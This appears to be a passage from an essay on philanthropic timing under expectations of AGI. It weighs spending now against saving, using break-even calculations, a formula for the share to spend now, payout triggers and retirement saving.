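
Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a response quoted by a commenter on Manifund's article. He expects that by the time the donor wants to spend the money, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well, funding will be plentiful, and the best chances to change the outcome will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI companies speeds up the danger. That effect is probably small for a donor who buys existing shares from another investor, because the company receives none of the money.

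The idea that money matters before AGI or not at all dates back to at least 2020. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from that year, listed both human extinction and a fabulously rich future among the objections to waiting. The essay on discount rates from the same year treated superintelligent AI as an event that could make all resources worthless in either of these ways. It converted a forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2043 into an annual risk of almost 3%. If someone now expects a 50% chance within six years, the annual risk is about 11%. With η at 1, a foundation that believed AGI would make money useless should therefore spend about 11% a year.

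According to that essay, it is also likely that people could go on using their savings for good purposes after AGI. Mowshowitz's list leaves out this possibility, in which people survive and keep control but haven't yet decided what to do with their new abilities. As a commenter on Manifund's article explains it, MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them could be worth more than preventing extinction. If he is right, the donor's questions about AI systems and space are among the most important that money could influence, and people may still be arguing about them after AGI.

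Mowshowitz's objection is strongest for safety work, because research on preventing a catastrophe is useless once the catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed. MacAskill thinks donors who save for later should also fund today's good opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a donor expects savings to grow tenfold after inflation. There is an 80% chance that people survive, a 70% chance that somebody then honours the fund's claim, and an 80% chance that the trustees keep to its purpose. Each dollar saved becomes, on average:

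$10 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = $4.48

Waiting is better if a dollar spent later does more than about 22% (1/4.48) as much good as a dollar spent today. The table shows how this break-even value changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Break-even | Optimistic value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the fund | 3 times | 74% | 100 times | 2.2% |
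| Survival | 50% | 36% | 95% | 19% |
| Claim honoured | 30% | 52% | 95% | 16% |
| Purpose kept | 50% | 36% | 95% | 19% |

If all three probabilities take their pessimistic values, the break-even is 133%, so a dollar given later would have to do more good than one given today. Changing any one of these probabilities moves the break-even by a factor of about two or three, while changing the assumed growth moves it by a factor of 33. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, which makes no assumptions about AI, similarly found that how ordinary donors invested mattered more than when they spent.

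Beliefs about what a later dollar can do differ far more than any of these. If a donor's influence depends on their share of the money, each later dollar in Manifund's example has 0.2% of the influence of a dollar given now, about a hundredth of what would make waiting worthwhile. If AI makes useful research ten times cheaper, each later dollar does ten times as much good as one spent today, which is 5,000 times the first figure. A donor deciding whether to save would therefore learn more from working out what the fund would buy, and who else would be buying it, than from refining their estimate of the chance of expropriation.

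Growth and the value of a later dollar also depend on each other. Suppose no new donors appear, but everyone already in a dispute holds AI shares and becomes ten times richer. Each later dollar then has 10% of the influence of a dollar today, below the 22% break-even. Waiting would be better only if the later decision were more than 2.2 times as important as the one the donor could influence today.

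The donor is right to count the risk of extinction only against waiting when the alternative is a malaria grant, which saves lives before the transition. But a grant made today to influence who owns resources in space will, like waiting, achieve nothing if everyone dies. The chance of survival therefore cancels out when the donor compares that grant with waiting, and the break-even falls to 18%. Manifund and Mowshowitz would add that some grants made today make survival more likely.

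### Splitting the money

The break-even calculation treats the choice as all or nothing. A large donor will usually do better by giving some money now and some later, because the best projects in each period run out. Suppose the donor is the main funder of a cause and η is 1. Let p be the chance that saved money is still usable for its purpose, and b the importance of the later opportunities compared with today's. The best share to spend now is:

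x = 1 / (1 + pb)

The fund's growth doesn't appear in this formula, just as the return dropped out of Trammell's rule. With the three probabilities used above, p is 0.448.

| Importance of later opportunities compared with today's | Share to spend now |
|---|---|
| The same | 69% |
| 2.2 times | 50% |
| 5.2 times | 30% |
| 42 times | 5% |

If "now" means the years up to 2029, Manifund's recommendation to spend 30% to 50% now fits a belief that later opportunities are two to five times as important. MacAskill's 5% fits a belief that they are about 42 times as important, or 19 times if there is no risk of losing the money. Neither argued this way, and a different η would give different numbers. A large ratio isn't absurd, since it would be around 30 if the years after 2029 contained a century's worth of important decisions and the time until then contained only an ordinary three or four years'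 worth. But this assumes that the years until 2029 are ordinary, which is doubtful because governments and companies may be deciding then who builds AGI and under what rules.

A donor who is unsure can spend in stages, for example by giving 10% a year and reconsidering once the employees' and founders' money is available. The donor then gets practice making grants while keeping most of the fund in reserve. Reich suggests that anyone who uses a donor-advised fund commit to paying out 10% to 20% a year.

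A fund could instead pay out when a particular event happens. AGI would be a poor trigger, as the Microsoft contract showed. Anthropic's plan to enlarge its Public Benefit Fund after a given rise in value uses a trigger that is much easier to check. For the donor's million dollars, better triggers might be a bill on the legal status of AI systems or the opening of treaty talks on resources in space. The deed would also need a final date for paying out, in case the important decision came in a form its author hadn't foreseen. Trustees would have to look for recipients in advance, because a trigger is of little use if they then take a year to find someone to fund.

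Donors whose wealth is still tied up have other options. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. If an employee borrowed $100,000 for a year at 8% (an illustrative rate), repaying the loan would take 1,232 shares at $87.64 each, or 2,160 if the price fell to $50. Two donors could also swap causes. One would give to AI safety now, and the other, who had planned to support AI safety later, would promise to fund the first donor's preferred cause instead. This gets money to urgent projects without a loan, but the second donor's promise could be as unreliable as any other pledge.

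The same post proposes that when large funders expand a project, they reimburse whoever first paid for it. If that became common, an early donor could help start one organisation, be reimbursed, and then give the same money to another. Reimbursement would reward donors for finding good projects early, but they cannot rely on it until a large funder commits to it.

### Saving for retirement

People saving for their own old age need only absolute wealth, so they can ignore what other donors will do. Even Mowshowitz, a strong critic of philanthropic saving, does not object to personal saving.

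Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that they will be dead or that nobody will honour their savings, a 30% chance that AI makes everyone so rich that savings are unnecessary, and a 40% chance that they will need the money. If each dollar saved triples after inflation by retirement, its expected value is $1.20, counting money they can't use or don't need as worth nothing. If the chance of needing it is only 20%, the expected value falls to 60 cents. Saving could still be sensible then, because people would need savings most if they lost their wages to AI and had no replacement income. A worker who expects AGI soon might reasonably save a little less than usual, or keep more of the money where they can reach it before retirement age, but stopping altogether would be risky.
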